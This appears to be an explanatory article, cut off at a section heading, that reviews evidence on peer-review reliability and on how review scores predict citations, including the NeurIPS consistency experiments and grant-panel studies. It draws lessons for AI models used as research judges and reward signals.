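# How well peer review predicts scientific impact, and what that means for AI judges of research

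## Research judges and the outcomes they stand in for

Peer review is the assessment of research by other researchers in the same field. Journals and conferences use it to choose papers, and funding agencies use it to choose proposals. Reviewers must give their opinions before anyone can see how the work turns out. Developers of AI systems now have the same problem on a larger scale, because their models write hypotheses, plans and papers much faster than people can find out which ones are worthwhile. A *research judge* is any person, model or procedure that scores a research idea, plan or paper before anyone knows its real outcome.

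### How peer review works

Authors send a paper to a journal or conference, where an editor (often called an "area chair" at a conference) rejects submissions that break the rules and sends the rest to reviewers, usually two to four. Each reviewer reads the paper alone, writes a report on its strengths and faults, and scores it on a form. The authors can often reply, and the reviewers can change their minds, before the editor decides. The *review score* is the number a reviewer gives for overall quality, though forms commonly ask for other scores too. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) used the guidelines of a large computational linguistics conference, and the reviews in the study had scores from 1 to 5 on nine criteria, including originality and impact.

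Nearly all of this work is unpaid, and graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors do much of it. The volume is growing quickly. The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 submissions, about double the previous year's, and its programme committee had 28,000 members.

Grant reviewers, by contrast, judge work that hasn't been done yet, so their scores are forecasts. They usually know the applicant's record. At the US National Institutes of Health, which funds biomedical research, a few assigned reviewers critique each proposal and score it from 1 (best) to 9. A panel then discusses the stronger proposals and its members vote. The agency averages the votes and multiplies by ten, and officials weigh that number against the budget and the agency's priorities.

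### Model reviewers, rubrics and reward

A *model reviewer* is a language model that reads research and gives a written review, a score or both. AAAI tried one at its 2026 conference, where each of 22,977 papers received at least two human reviews and one from a system that used OpenAI's GPT-5. Verma had six OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 review 137 anonymised manuscripts from a 2017 conference that had accepted fewer than a quarter of its submissions. Four of the models accepted almost every paper and the other two accepted about two-thirds. That makes them useless as a filter with a fixed pass mark, but they might still be able to rank papers, because a reviewer who gives only 4s and 5s may still give the 5s to the better papers.

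A *rubric* breaks the overall opinion into a list of requirements, which a grader marks one at a time. *DR Tulu* (2025), a project that trains models to write long answers from sources they look up, gives each item a weight and has a language model mark it 0, 0.5 or 1. Suppose a rubric for a drug trial asks for a control group (weight 3), a justified sample size (weight 2) and a plan for patients who drop out (weight 1). A proposal with a control group, a partly justified sample size and nothing on dropouts earns 3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0 = 4 points out of 6. *DR Tulu* argues that concrete items leave the grading model less room for bias.

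Either kind of score can serve as a *reward*, the number a model is trained to increase in reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a task, a grader scores each one, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable. This cycle repeats many thousands of times. For a coding task, the grader can run the program. But as Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *PaperGym*, a research plan has no verifiable answer, so a judge has to score it. The judge's score is the training procedure's only measure of quality, so if the judge gives higher scores to plans with longer methods sections, the model will learn to write longer ones.

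### Reliability and predictive validity

Two measurements help in deciding whether to trust a judge, and both usually take the form of a correlation. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how closely two quantities rise and fall together. People's heights in centimetres and in inches correlate at 1, and their heights and the last digits of their phone numbers at about 0. For paired values x and y with averages x̄ and ȳ, the formula is

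r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²].

*Reliability* is how far independent reviewers of the same work give the same score. Say one reviewer gives five papers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a second gives the same papers 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4. The top of the formula comes to 3 and the bottom to 10, so r = 0.3. (Five papers are far too few for a real estimate; the NeurIPS machine learning conference has sent hundreds of submissions to two separate committees to get one.)

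*Predictive validity* is how closely scores given now track an outcome measured later. Suppose the same five papers, in the first reviewer's order, have 4, 8, 32, 2 and 16 citations after ten years. On a logarithmic scale that counts doublings, these become 2, 3, 5, 1 and 4, and their correlation with the reviewer's scores is 0.2. If scores and outcomes both follow a bell curve, a judge with a correlation of 0.3 picks the better of two random papers about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

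Low reliability limits predictive validity, since a score that depends mostly on who happened to review the paper cannot carry much information about the paper. But high reliability does not guarantee high validity, because two copies of one model can agree almost perfectly and still make all the same mistakes.

### Citations, replication and later importance

Predictive validity has to be tested against a measurable outcome, but research quality can't be observed directly. Traag (2022), in *Citation models and research evaluation*, calls this the fundamental problem of the field. Researchers instead use outcomes that quality partly causes, and three of these recur in the evidence on peer review.

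Citations are the easiest outcome to get. The first ones appear within a year or two, but in one analysis that Traag reviews, the pattern for a single journal's papers took about ten years to settle. Counts are also extremely uneven. When researchers divide each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, the results roughly fit a lognormal distribution (one whose logarithm follows a bell curve) with a variance of about 1.3 on the log scale. In that distribution, the median paper gets about half the average number of citations, while a paper at the edge of the top 1% gets more than seven times the average. Most analyses therefore use the logarithm of citations, so that a handful of famous papers don't dominate the result.

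It is harder to correct for what a citation count misses. Papers in fast-growing fields get more citations. Authors stop citing work once everybody knows it, as economists do when they write "Nash equilibrium" without citing Nash. Some retracted papers keep getting citations from authors who seem unaware of the retraction. Luck also affects the count, and Traag suggests treating it as one draw from a range of counts the paper could have had. A judge that predicted citations perfectly would be predicting some of that luck.

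*Replication* means repeating a study with new data to see whether its finding holds. It is a more direct measure of truth than citations are. An online psychology experiment may take a few months to repeat and a clinical trial several years, but nobody tries to replicate most papers, so this outcome is usually missing. A single attempt can also mislead, because a replication with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect will miss one real effect in five on average. Replication doesn't show whether a finding matters, since a trivial result can replicate every time.

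Funders and scientists mostly want later importance, which is the vaguest of the three outcomes and the slowest to appear. Researchers try to measure it by prizes, use in later technology, or the opinions of experts looking back. In medicine, an idea takes 10 to 15 years to reach the pharmacy, according to Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026). It argues that AI may make promising molecules much easier to find but do little to shorten the time needed to prove that they work in patients. Experts looking back know which papers became famous, so their opinions are not independent of citations, and they will leave out good ideas that nobody followed up.

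### Correctness and importance in 722 manuscripts

Correctness and importance are easier to separate in mathematics than in any laboratory science. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, all by a model it had not released. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI maths release* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and that each result took about three hours of computing on average.

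About 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the language, explains that if the code compiles and passes some further tests, it does prove the statement written in it. Somebody still has to confirm that this is the statement in the paper. The post gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. For about 38 of the 290 results with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. The code for the paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question open since 1960, proves a corollary, for example.

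A competent reader can find and close these gaps. Errors in the unchecked papers can also surface quickly. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three within a day because a sign error had broken an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three had Lean code.

No program can do the same for importance. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, had to rate it by hand, and they rated formal proof, significance, originality, follow-up work and practical use separately. A paper can rate high on one of these and low on another. For example, one paper established the first zero-free strip for the Riemann zeta function, which governs how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. It had a Lean proof, and Leech and colleagues called its significance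 unprecedented, found four other papers in the release that cite it, and rated its practical use "none". They also note that the release covers 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI models, which were themselves acting as research judges.

In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the results, but he thought direct practical use was the wrong test. He expected the value to come once mathematicians had understood the new ideas and applied them elsewhere. When he wrote, almost nobody had understood any of the proofs. A computer can check the Lean proofs now, but evidence about how important they are will emerge over years and depend partly on how many people read them.

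Mathematics is a favourable case. If a problem has been open since 1960, experts have spent decades on it because they thought it worth solving, so they had already done some of the judging before the model started, whereas a new hypothesis in biology has no such record.

### The argument in premises

Several writers have made the general claim that slow real-world feedback limits what AI can do. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a well-known version of it in 2025. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on their joint work, Narayanan follows a technology from invention through products to adoption and finds speed limits at every stage, partly because testing a model does not show whether a product built on it is useful. Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes a long causal chain between a gain in capability and its effect on society. An article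 on drug discovery in the Timmerman Report similarly argues that AI does especially well when there are enough relevant observations, a well-specified objective, and fast, cheap and trustworthy feedback.

Applied to AI that does research, the claim becomes an argument with three premises:

1. The outcomes that show whether research was worth doing arrive years after the work, so anyone who wants to reward it sooner must use a judge in their place.
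2. The best available judges predict those outcomes only weakly.
3. A model trained on a judge's scores gets better at research only to the extent that the scores track its real worth.

The conclusion is that AI trained on such judges will improve slowly at research whose worth cannot be checked quickly. Progress could still be fast where a quick check exists, and the mathematics release is consistent with this.

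The first premise is hard to dispute for drugs but weaker for something like a faster algorithm, which anyone can time in an afternoon. The second has to be settled by evidence, and the answer may differ between citations, replication and importance. The third is complicated because the same low correlation can arise in two ways. The judge's errors may be random, in which case they tend to cancel over many thousands of training examples, and a model may still learn a good deal from them. Or the judge may consistently reward something other than quality, such as a fashionable topic, in which case more training makes matters worse.

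The main objection to the argument is to its second premise. Most of the evidence for that premise concerns human reviewers, and an AI judge need not copy them. Developers could train one on the citations that past papers received, or have it mark plans against rubrics drawn from published papers, as *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) does. Machine learning experts in that project's human study judged the trained model's plans to be better. That is encouraging, but the experts were assessing plans that nobody had carried out yet, so they were in the same position as a grant panel. A judge trained on citations avoids that problem but takes on the faults of citations. Traag also warns that an indicator that was valid while people only observed it may stop being valid once they act on it, and this applies to any such measure.

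## Measuring how far reviewers agree

Agreement between reviewers is the first thing to check, but an ordinary correlation can overstate it. Suppose one reviewer gives three papers 4, 5 and 6, and another gives them 2, 3 and 4. Their scores have a correlation of 1, even though the first reviewer scores every paper two points higher.

The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) counts that gap as disagreement. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the papers:

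ICC = variance between papers / (variance between papers + all other variance).

An ICC of 1 means reviewers always give a paper the same score. An ICC of 0 means two scores for one paper differ as much as scores for two different papers. In the simplest version of the calculation, the reviewers in the example have an ICC of 0, because their two-point gap is as large as the differences between the papers.

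For yes-or-no decisions, the usual measure is *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two reviewers who each accept a random 20% of papers will agree on 68% of them, since both accept 4% and both reject 64%. If real reviewers with the same acceptance rate agree on 76%, κ is (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25, meaning they achieved a quarter of the agreement possible beyond chance.

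### Agreement on journal manuscripts

*A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) provides the standard figures for journals. It found 84 studies of reviewer agreement from 1966 to 2008 and combined the 48 that gave enough information, which covered 19,443 manuscripts. The average reliability of a single reviewer was 0.34 in studies that used the ICC or an ordinary correlation, and 0.17 in studies that used kappa. The 0.34 figure means that about a third of the variation in scores reflected something the reviewers agreed on about the manuscript.

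Even the average of 0.34 is probably too high. Bornmann and colleagues found that larger studies reported less agreement, with an expected reliability of 0.40 for a study of 100 manuscripts and 0.34 for one of 500. They attributed this to publication bias, since small studies that find low agreement tend to stay unpublished. Studies that didn't describe their rating scale, which they took as a sign of poor quality, also reported higher agreement. An average that gives large studies much more weight was 0.23.

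Agreement did not differ detectably between the natural and social sciences, between periods, or between reviews where the reviewers knew who had written the manuscript and reviews where they didn't.

### Agreement on grant proposals

Agreement among grant reviewers is similar or lower. The largest recent study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), covers 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. A single review had a reliability between 0.18 and 0.29, depending on the funder. Scores from specialists in a proposal's topic lay about 15% further apart than those from general panel members, though the researchers had expected specialists to agree more. Specialists may know more of the points on which informed people differ, or funders may send them the hardest proposals.

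Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, had 43 reviewers assess a common set of 25 applications under conditions that copied those of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The researchers found no agreement in either the scores or the written critiques. The reviewers also had no common rule for turning a number of strengths and weaknesses into a score. Hamilton (2018) reports in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* that each reviewer was consistent across applications, but reviewers differed in how much a weakness should affect the score.

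NIH reviewers may still be able to tell good proposals from bad ones. All 25 applications had eventually won funding, some at the first attempt and some after revision, so the sample had no really weak ones. A correlation weakens when the sample includes only high-scoring cases, because little real difference remains for reviewers to agree about. This effect is called *range restriction*. In *Local versus global inter-rater reliability*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee showed how large it can be, using 72 biomedical proposals with three reviewers each, from a programme that resembles the NIH's main grant. Over all 72, the reliability of one reviewer was 0.37 or 0.43, depending on the estimation method. When they kept only the top-scoring proposals, some of the estimates fell to exactly zero.

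This objection limits Pier and colleagues' result to strong proposals, but a funder that can pay for only a tenth of its applications has to choose among them. Erosheva and colleagues accept that it matters whether reviewers can agree on strong proposals, but argue that existing scores can't settle this, because the reviewers were using a scale meant for every application, good or bad. Reviewers who saw only the best applications and had to distinguish between them might do better.

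Range restriction also explains some results that look contradictory. At one of the Norwegian funders, the Foundation Dam, reviewers' scores differed least, by about half a point on a seven-point scale, yet reliability was the lowest of the four. Its applications all received similar scores, so half a point was enough to change their order. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* (Pina, Hren and Marušić, 2015) reported good agreement on 24,897 European Union proposals because the scores for a typical proposal lay only 5.4 points from their average on a 100-point scale. We can't tell from that figure whether the reviewers ranked the proposals alike, because it doesn't include how much average scores differed between proposals.

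### What discussion does to agreement

In an earlier experiment by the Wisconsin group behind the 2018 study, discussion increased agreement within panels but did not appear to increase it between panels. For *Your comments are meaner than your score* (2017), Pier, Raclaw and colleagues set up four panels of experienced NIH reviewers, gave them overlapping sets of cancer research applications, and filmed the meetings. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect. Among the three reviewers assigned to each application within a panel, alpha rose from 0.09 before discussion to 0.55 afterwards. Between panels, alpha for the average score fell from 0.23 to −0.05 once every panel member had voted. Only 12 applications were discussed by more than one panel, so the between-panel result is rough.

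In one panel, for example, the three reviewers of an application had each announced a 4, on a scale where 1 is best. The chair remarked that the panel had raised serious concerns for such a good score, and all three changed to 5. The panel's final score was 50, while another panel gave the same application 30.

### The NeurIPS experiments

Most studies compare individual reviewers, but the NeurIPS conference has twice repeated the whole process, from reviews to decisions. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as programme chairs in 2014 and look back at it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They split the reviewers into two committees and had both review about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions, chosen at random. The reviewers didn't know which papers had gone to both committees, although the area chairs did.

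Both committees reached a decision on 166 papers. They both accepted 22, both rejected 101, and disagreed on 43, or 25.9% (the main text gives 25.0%). Committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would have disagreed on 37.5%. The two committees' decisions have a kappa of 0.33, and their average scores correlated at 0.55.

People were upset that the second committee rejected 21 of the 43 papers the first had accepted. At that rate, a rerun of the conference would have replaced about half the programme. This figure is rough because there were so few papers, and Cortes and Lawrence give a plausible range of 38% to 64% for the share of accepted papers that would be accepted again.

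By 2021 the conference had grown more than fivefold, and many researchers thought its reviewing had become noisier. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 882 papers, this time without the committees knowing about it. The growth had made no visible difference to consistency. The committees disagreed on 203 papers (23.0%), compared with 35.1% expected from random decisions at the same acceptance rate. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. Kappa was 0.34, and the committees' average final scores correlated at 0.586.

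The 23.0% disagreement rate could arguably be higher or lower. It counts as agreements 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews, and without them the rate is 27% (203 of 764). But many of the disagreements were mild. Area chairs could mark a decision as one that might go up or down a grade, and if these near misses count as agreements, the rate drops to 16.0%. Some authors also put most of their effort into answering the friendlier set of reviews, which may have made the two decisions more likely to differ.

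Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the area chairs for the 203 split decisions to look at the other committee's reviews. In 48% of the answers, the chair said the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In 45% the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7% the chair thought the other committee was right. Sometimes one committee had found an error in a proof or a closely related earlier paper that the other had missed. For 24 papers, the three or four reviewers on each committee were unanimous, but the two committees reached opposite decisions.

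### Agreement on the best papers

NeurIPS gives the accepted papers it rates highest a talk ("oral") or a short presentation ("spotlight"), and the rest get a poster. In 2021 one committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers for an oral or spotlight and the other chose 25. The two lists shared 3 papers, where random choice would have produced about 1 (kappa = 0.08). When one committee chose a paper for a spotlight, the other rejected it more than half the time. The committees chose six papers for orals between them and never the same one, but each of the six was also accepted by the other committee, at least as a poster.

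Beygelzimer and colleagues also worked out how stable the programme would have been with a stricter or looser standard.

| Share of papers accepted | Accepted papers that the other committee would reject | The same figure for random choices |
|---|---|---|
| 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% |
| 22.7% (actual) | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% |
| 3.1% (orals and spotlights only) | 88.8% | 96.9% |

The stricter the standard, the more the result depends on which committee reviews the paper. Part of this effect is statistical. Suppose both committees' scores follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.586 over the whole range. If each committee accepts its top 22.7%, they will share about half their choices, as the real committees did. If each takes only its top 3.1%, they will share about a quarter, or roughly seven papers out of 27. The real committees shared three. The difference could be due to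 chance, or to the fact that orals and spotlights were also chosen for things like interest to a broad audience, about which people may disagree more than they do about overall quality.

Grant reviewers show a similar pattern. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* set a hypothetical funding line on a five-point scale. Pairs of reviewers agreed on which side of the line an application belonged for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Their scores were further apart for the poorer applications, but disagreeing over whether a proposal is fair or deficient doesn't affect its funding, while a small disagreement about an excellent proposal can decide whether it is funded.

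A developer with ten thousand machine-written ideas and the money to test fifty needs a research judge that can identify the best 0.5 per cent. A judge can be quite good at rejecting the weak half and still produce an almost arbitrary list of the best fifty.

### Harsh reviewers and differences of opinion

Programme chairs have long suspected that much of the disagreement comes from harsh and generous reviewers, which would be easy to correct. The 2014 chairs fitted a model that separates this from the rest. It treats the score that reviewer *j* gives paper *i* as a sum of three parts:

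score = *f*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *ε*ᵢⱼ.

Here *f* is the part of the paper's score that all reviewers share, *b* is the reviewer's general harshness or generosity, and *ε* is this reviewer's own opinion of this paper. Suppose an average paper gets a 5, and reviewers generally think a particular paper is one point better. If its reviewer marks every paper down half a point and takes off another point because they dislike this paper's approach, it gets 5 + 1 − 0.5 − 1 = 4.5.

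The model can separate the parts because most reviewers read several papers and each paper has several reviewers. A reviewer who gives every paper low scores is probably harsh, and a paper that gets low scores from every reviewer is probably weak. The remaining variation in scores goes into *ε*, which therefore includes the effects of haste and bad moods as well as considered opinion.

From about 6,000 scores, Cortes and Lawrence estimated variances of 1.28 for the shared part, 0.24 for harshness and 1.27 for individual opinion. Harshness is less than a tenth of the total. Without any correction, the reliability of one reviewer is 1.28 / (1.28 + 0.24 + 1.27) = 0.46, and removing harshness raises it only to 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27) = 0.50. Hesselberg and colleagues found a similarly small effect in the Norwegian data, calculating that putting every reviewer on the same scale would reduce disagreement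 by about 1.5%. Rescaling scores takes little effort and is worth doing, but it won't remove most of the disagreement, which is about particular papers.

### Averaging more reviewers

Individual opinions do shrink when there are more of them to average. If a score has a shared part with variance S and an individual part with variance E, the average of *k* reviewers keeps all of S but only E/*k* of the rest. For a single-reviewer reliability of *r*, this leads to the Spearman-Brown formula for the reliability of the average:

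R = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With the journal average of 0.34, three reviewers give a reliability of 1.02 / 1.68 = 0.61, and ten give 3.4 / 4.06 = 0.84. The first few extra reviewers help most. The Norwegian funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, but they typically use three to five.

Some tasks need even more. Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, analysed an experiment in which 412 scientists each scored three of 48 NIH proposals, so that every proposal had about 26 reviews. Three reviewers gave a reliability of only 0.2 for overall impact, and 0.5 took twelve. For the significance of the proposed work, 0.5 took at least seventeen. (These proposals had also all won funding in the end, which lowers the figures.)

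The formula also suggests that the 2014 estimate of 0.50 for a single reviewer's reliability is too high. Cortes and Lawrence say that this figure, from their model, fits the correlation of 0.55 between the committees, but each committee's score was an average of at least three reviewers. If one reviewer had a reliability of 0.50, averages of three should have correlated at 0.75. A correlation of 0.55 implies a single-reviewer reliability of about 0.29, and the same calculation for 2021 gives about 0.32. Both are close to the journal average.

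One plausible reason is that reviewers on the same committee discussed the papers with each other. The model would have counted the resulting agreement in their scores as shared quality, although the other committee had never heard the discussion. This would be a milder version of what happened in the filmed NIH panels. Anyone who estimates reliability from reviewers who could see each other's scores may therefore overestimate it.

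### The ceiling on predictive validity

A short formula gives the limit that reliability puts on predictive validity. Random error in either the score or the outcome dilutes the correlation between them, so that even if the stable parts of the two matched perfectly, the correlation could be at most

√(reliability of the score × reliability of the outcome).

The correlation of 0.55 between the NeurIPS committees estimates the reliability of one committee's average score. If the outcome had no random error, the ceiling on the score's correlation with it would be √0.55 = 0.74. Real outcomes contain luck, and if the outcome's reliability were, say, 0.6, the ceiling would be √(0.55 × 0.6) = 0.57.

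Peer review seems to predict impact much less well than either figure would allow. When Cortes and Lawrence followed up the 2014 papers, the correlation between review scores and later citations was far below both figures. They analysed accepted and rejected papers separately, which lowers the ceiling because each group covers a narrower range of scores, but noise among reviewers is still unlikely to explain the whole gap.

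The calculation can also estimate how much adding reviewers would improve prediction. Suppose a committee's average score has a reliability of 0.55 and correlates with some outcome at 0.2. Averaging the scores of an unlimited number of similar reviewers would remove all the individual error, but it would raise the correlation only to 0.2 / √0.55 ≈ 0.27. The remaining gap from a perfect correlation would have to come from luck in the outcome, or from reviewers agreeing on things that have little to do with it.

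### Agreement and correctness

Reviewers can agree for bad reasons. Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that accept papers according to how many references they contain. The committees would make the same decisions, but those decisions would be worthless. Something similar may have happened in the NIH experiment, where reviewers agreed most about the quality of the investigator. Forscher and colleagues suspect that the reviewers were counting past publications and grants, which anyone can do consistently, whether or not the count is a good measure of the proposal.

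Some researchers treat very high agreement as a bad sign. Bornmann and colleagues cite the view that it may mean an editor has chosen reviewers who are too alike. An editor who picks a statistician and a clinician for a drug trial should expect them to notice different faults, and the average of their ratings may be better as a result. Cortes and Lawrence add that if errors are unavoidable, it is better for different committees to make different ones. A paper that one committee wrongly rejects then has a chance with the next, but if every committee shares a prejudice, they will all reject the same kind of work.

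This matters more for a model reviewer, because it is easy to run one many times and average the scores. The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that reviewers' errors are independent, but runs of the same model share errors. Suppose a model's score is the sum of three independent parts: the paper's real quality, with a variance of 1; a fixed bias toward some irrelevant feature such as confident writing, also with a variance of 1; and random variation between runs, with a variance of 0.5. Two runs will then correlate at (1 + 1) / 2.5 = 0.80, and the formula gives the average of ten runs a reliability of 0.98. But one run correlates with real quality at only 1/√2.5 = 0.63, and the ten-run average at 1/√2.05 = 0.70. More runs cannot raise that correlation above 1/√2 = 0.71, because every run has the same bias.

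Ten human reviewers might each make larger errors, with a variance of 2, but make them independently. Agreement between any two would be only 1/3, about the average for journals. One reviewer's scores would correlate with real quality at 0.58, which is worse than one run of the model, but the average of all ten would correlate at 1/√1.2 = 0.91. Real reviewers share fashions and prejudices too, so they wouldn't do as well, but anyone who chose between the two panels by how well their members agreed would choose the model and get the worse judge. More runs of the same model can't reveal its bias toward confident writing. A developer could find it by changing a paper's style but not its content, or by comparing the scores with an outcome that doesn't depend on the model.

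## Comparing paper review scores with later citations

Reviewers don't decide how often other researchers will cite a paper, so citations can be used to test whether reviewers are right, beyond whether they agree with each other. The correlation between review scores and later citations depends heavily on which papers a study includes. Including only accepted papers makes reviewers look less accurate than they are, while including all submissions can make them look more accurate than they are.

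### How range restriction shrinks a correlation

Many studies cover only accepted papers, because rejected ones are hard to trace and most journals keep their reviews confidential. Accepted papers nearly all have high scores, and this narrow range weakens the correlation between scores and citations, an effect called range restriction.

A standard formula gives the size of the effect. Let *r* be the correlation over all submissions. Let *u* be the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the scores in the chosen group, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores. The correlation within the group is then

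*ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²).

Suppose review scores follow a bell curve and correlate with citation impact at 0.30 over all submissions, and a conference accepts the top quarter by score. The top quarter of a bell curve has 0.49 times the spread of the whole, so the correlation among accepted papers is

(0.30 × 0.49) / √(1 − 0.09 + 0.09 × 0.24) = 0.147 / 0.965 = 0.15.

The correlation has halved, although the reviewers are exactly as good as before. Among the rejected three-quarters, the scores are more spread out (*u* = 0.73) and the correlation is 0.22. An extra point of score goes with the same average rise in citations everywhere on the scale, so the difference between 0.22 and 0.15 doesn't mean that these reviewers judge weak papers better than strong ones.

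That average rise, the slope of a regression line, doesn't shrink when the range of scores does, so it is worth reporting alongside the correlation. Real conferences select less strictly by score than the example assumes. Area chairs consider more than the average score, so some accepted papers have lower scores than some rejected ones, and the correlation shrinks less than in the example.

### Citations that come from acceptance

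Analyzing accepted and rejected papers together avoids range restriction, but acceptance may itself bring readers and citations. Suppose that review scores are worthless, but a conference accepts the top quarter of papers by score and acceptance doubles a paper's citations. With the usual spread of citations within a field, the scores will correlate with the logarithm of citations at about 0.19 across all submissions. The correlation will be zero within the accepted group and within the rejected group.

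*Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (2023) found that more selective conferences had higher median citation counts, and it lists several possible reasons. Reviewers may pick better papers, a prestigious conference may make its papers more visible, or authors who expect few citations may submit to less selective conferences. Accepting papers at random would separate these explanations, but conferences don't run that experiment, so nobody knows how much each one contributes.

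Some evidence suggests that the venue matters less than people assume. *Do top conferences contain well cited papers or junk?* (2019) cites Per Seglen's conclusion that highly cited papers make a venue good, not the other way round. It also found that, at one computer vision conference, talks from 2008 (4% of submissions) had about the same spread of citations as posters from 2014 (30% of submissions). However, the posters came six years later and may have had a larger field to cite them.

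A better approach is to compare rejected papers with others in the journal that eventually published them, so that the venue is the same. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* did this and found that rejected manuscripts got on average only 40% as many citations as the median paper in their new journal, which suggests a real difference between the papers. Calcagno and colleagues had found the opposite in a 2012 author survey covering 80,748 biomedical articles: papers previously rejected by another journal got more citations than papers published by the first journal they were submitted to. The survey's 37% response rate may have biased this result, and rejection may also have led some authors to improve their papers.

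The safest way to test a judge is to calculate the correlation separately for accepted and rejected papers, then account for range restriction in each group.

### Field, age and a few famous papers

Differences between fields and years can create or hide a correlation between review scores and citations. If reviewers in a fast-growing field are generous, its papers will have both higher scores and more citations, even if the reviewers can't tell which of those papers are better. Comparing each paper only with others from its field and year avoids this problem and can change the results a great deal. When Misha Teplitskiy and Von Bakanic divided the citations of sociology articles by the average for their topic, the adjusted counts had a correlation of only 0.13 with the original counts.

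Citation counts vary widely even among papers at a selective venue. *The Impact Market to Save Conference Peer Review* (2025) reports that papers at ISCA, a computer architecture conference that accepts 18% of submissions, had a median of 23 citations, while the most cited paper had more than 600. When two groups of papers are compared by average citations, one or two papers cited that often can determine which group has the higher average.

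### The 2014 NeurIPS papers seven years later

Cortes and Lawrence compared the average review scores of papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2014, corrected for harsh and generous reviewers, with the papers' citations in 2021. They defined citation impact as log₁₀(1 + citations), adding 1 so that uncited papers could be included.

For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 0.05, which shows no sign of a relationship. A search by title and author for all 1,264 rejected papers found 680. Other venues, many of them respected conferences, had published 427 of them, and the rest were available only as preprints or on web pages. For these 680 papers, the correlation was 0.22, with a standard error of 0.04. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

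Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the conference was good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. They may be right, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because range restriction would produce part of that pattern and chance could produce the rest. In the earlier example, reviewers with an overall correlation of 0.30 would have a correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers, which matches the conference's figure, and 0.15 among accepted papers. Range restriction therefore explains 0.07 of the 0.17 gap between the two groups. The remaining 0.10 is less than two standard errors, given the uncertainty in both figures, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

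The 0.22 correlation for rejected papers is uncertain. The 584 untraced papers probably include many that were never published or cited, and if those also had low scores, the true correlation is higher. But rejected papers with good scores may have later got into better conferences and gained readers there, which would inflate the figure.

### Asking reviewers about impact

The 2014 review form also asked whether a paper might have a major impact or was incremental and unlikely to have much. Among accepted papers, the answers correlated with citations at 0.16. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, on a scale from 1 to 5, correlated even more strongly, at 0.25.

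These comparisons understate how well the overall score predicts citations. Area chairs chose papers largely by that score, so acceptance narrowed its range much more than that of the other two answers. If the overall score had a correlation of 0.30 with citations across all submissions, the correlation would have dropped to 0.15 among accepted papers, about the same as for the impact question.

A better reason to take the impact question seriously is that noise in the answers lowered their correlation with citations, which was 0.16. The two committees' averages correlated at only 0.27, so averaging an unlimited number of reviewers would have raised the correlation with citations to roughly 0.16 / √0.27 ≈ 0.31. The estimate is rough because the 0.27 comes from accepted and rejected papers together and the 0.16 from accepted papers alone. But it suggests that anyone who wants to judge impact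 should ask many reviewers about it directly.

The result for confidence is harder to use. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers are more confident about clearly written papers, which other researchers then find easier to cite. The two committees' confidence scores correlated at 0.39, so confidence partly depends on the paper. It might also depend on the topic, since a paper on a popular method will have reviewers who know the area well and, later, more researchers with reason to cite it. A developer who used confidence as a reward could end up training a model to write clearly or to choose popular topics.

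### Economics, medicine and sociology

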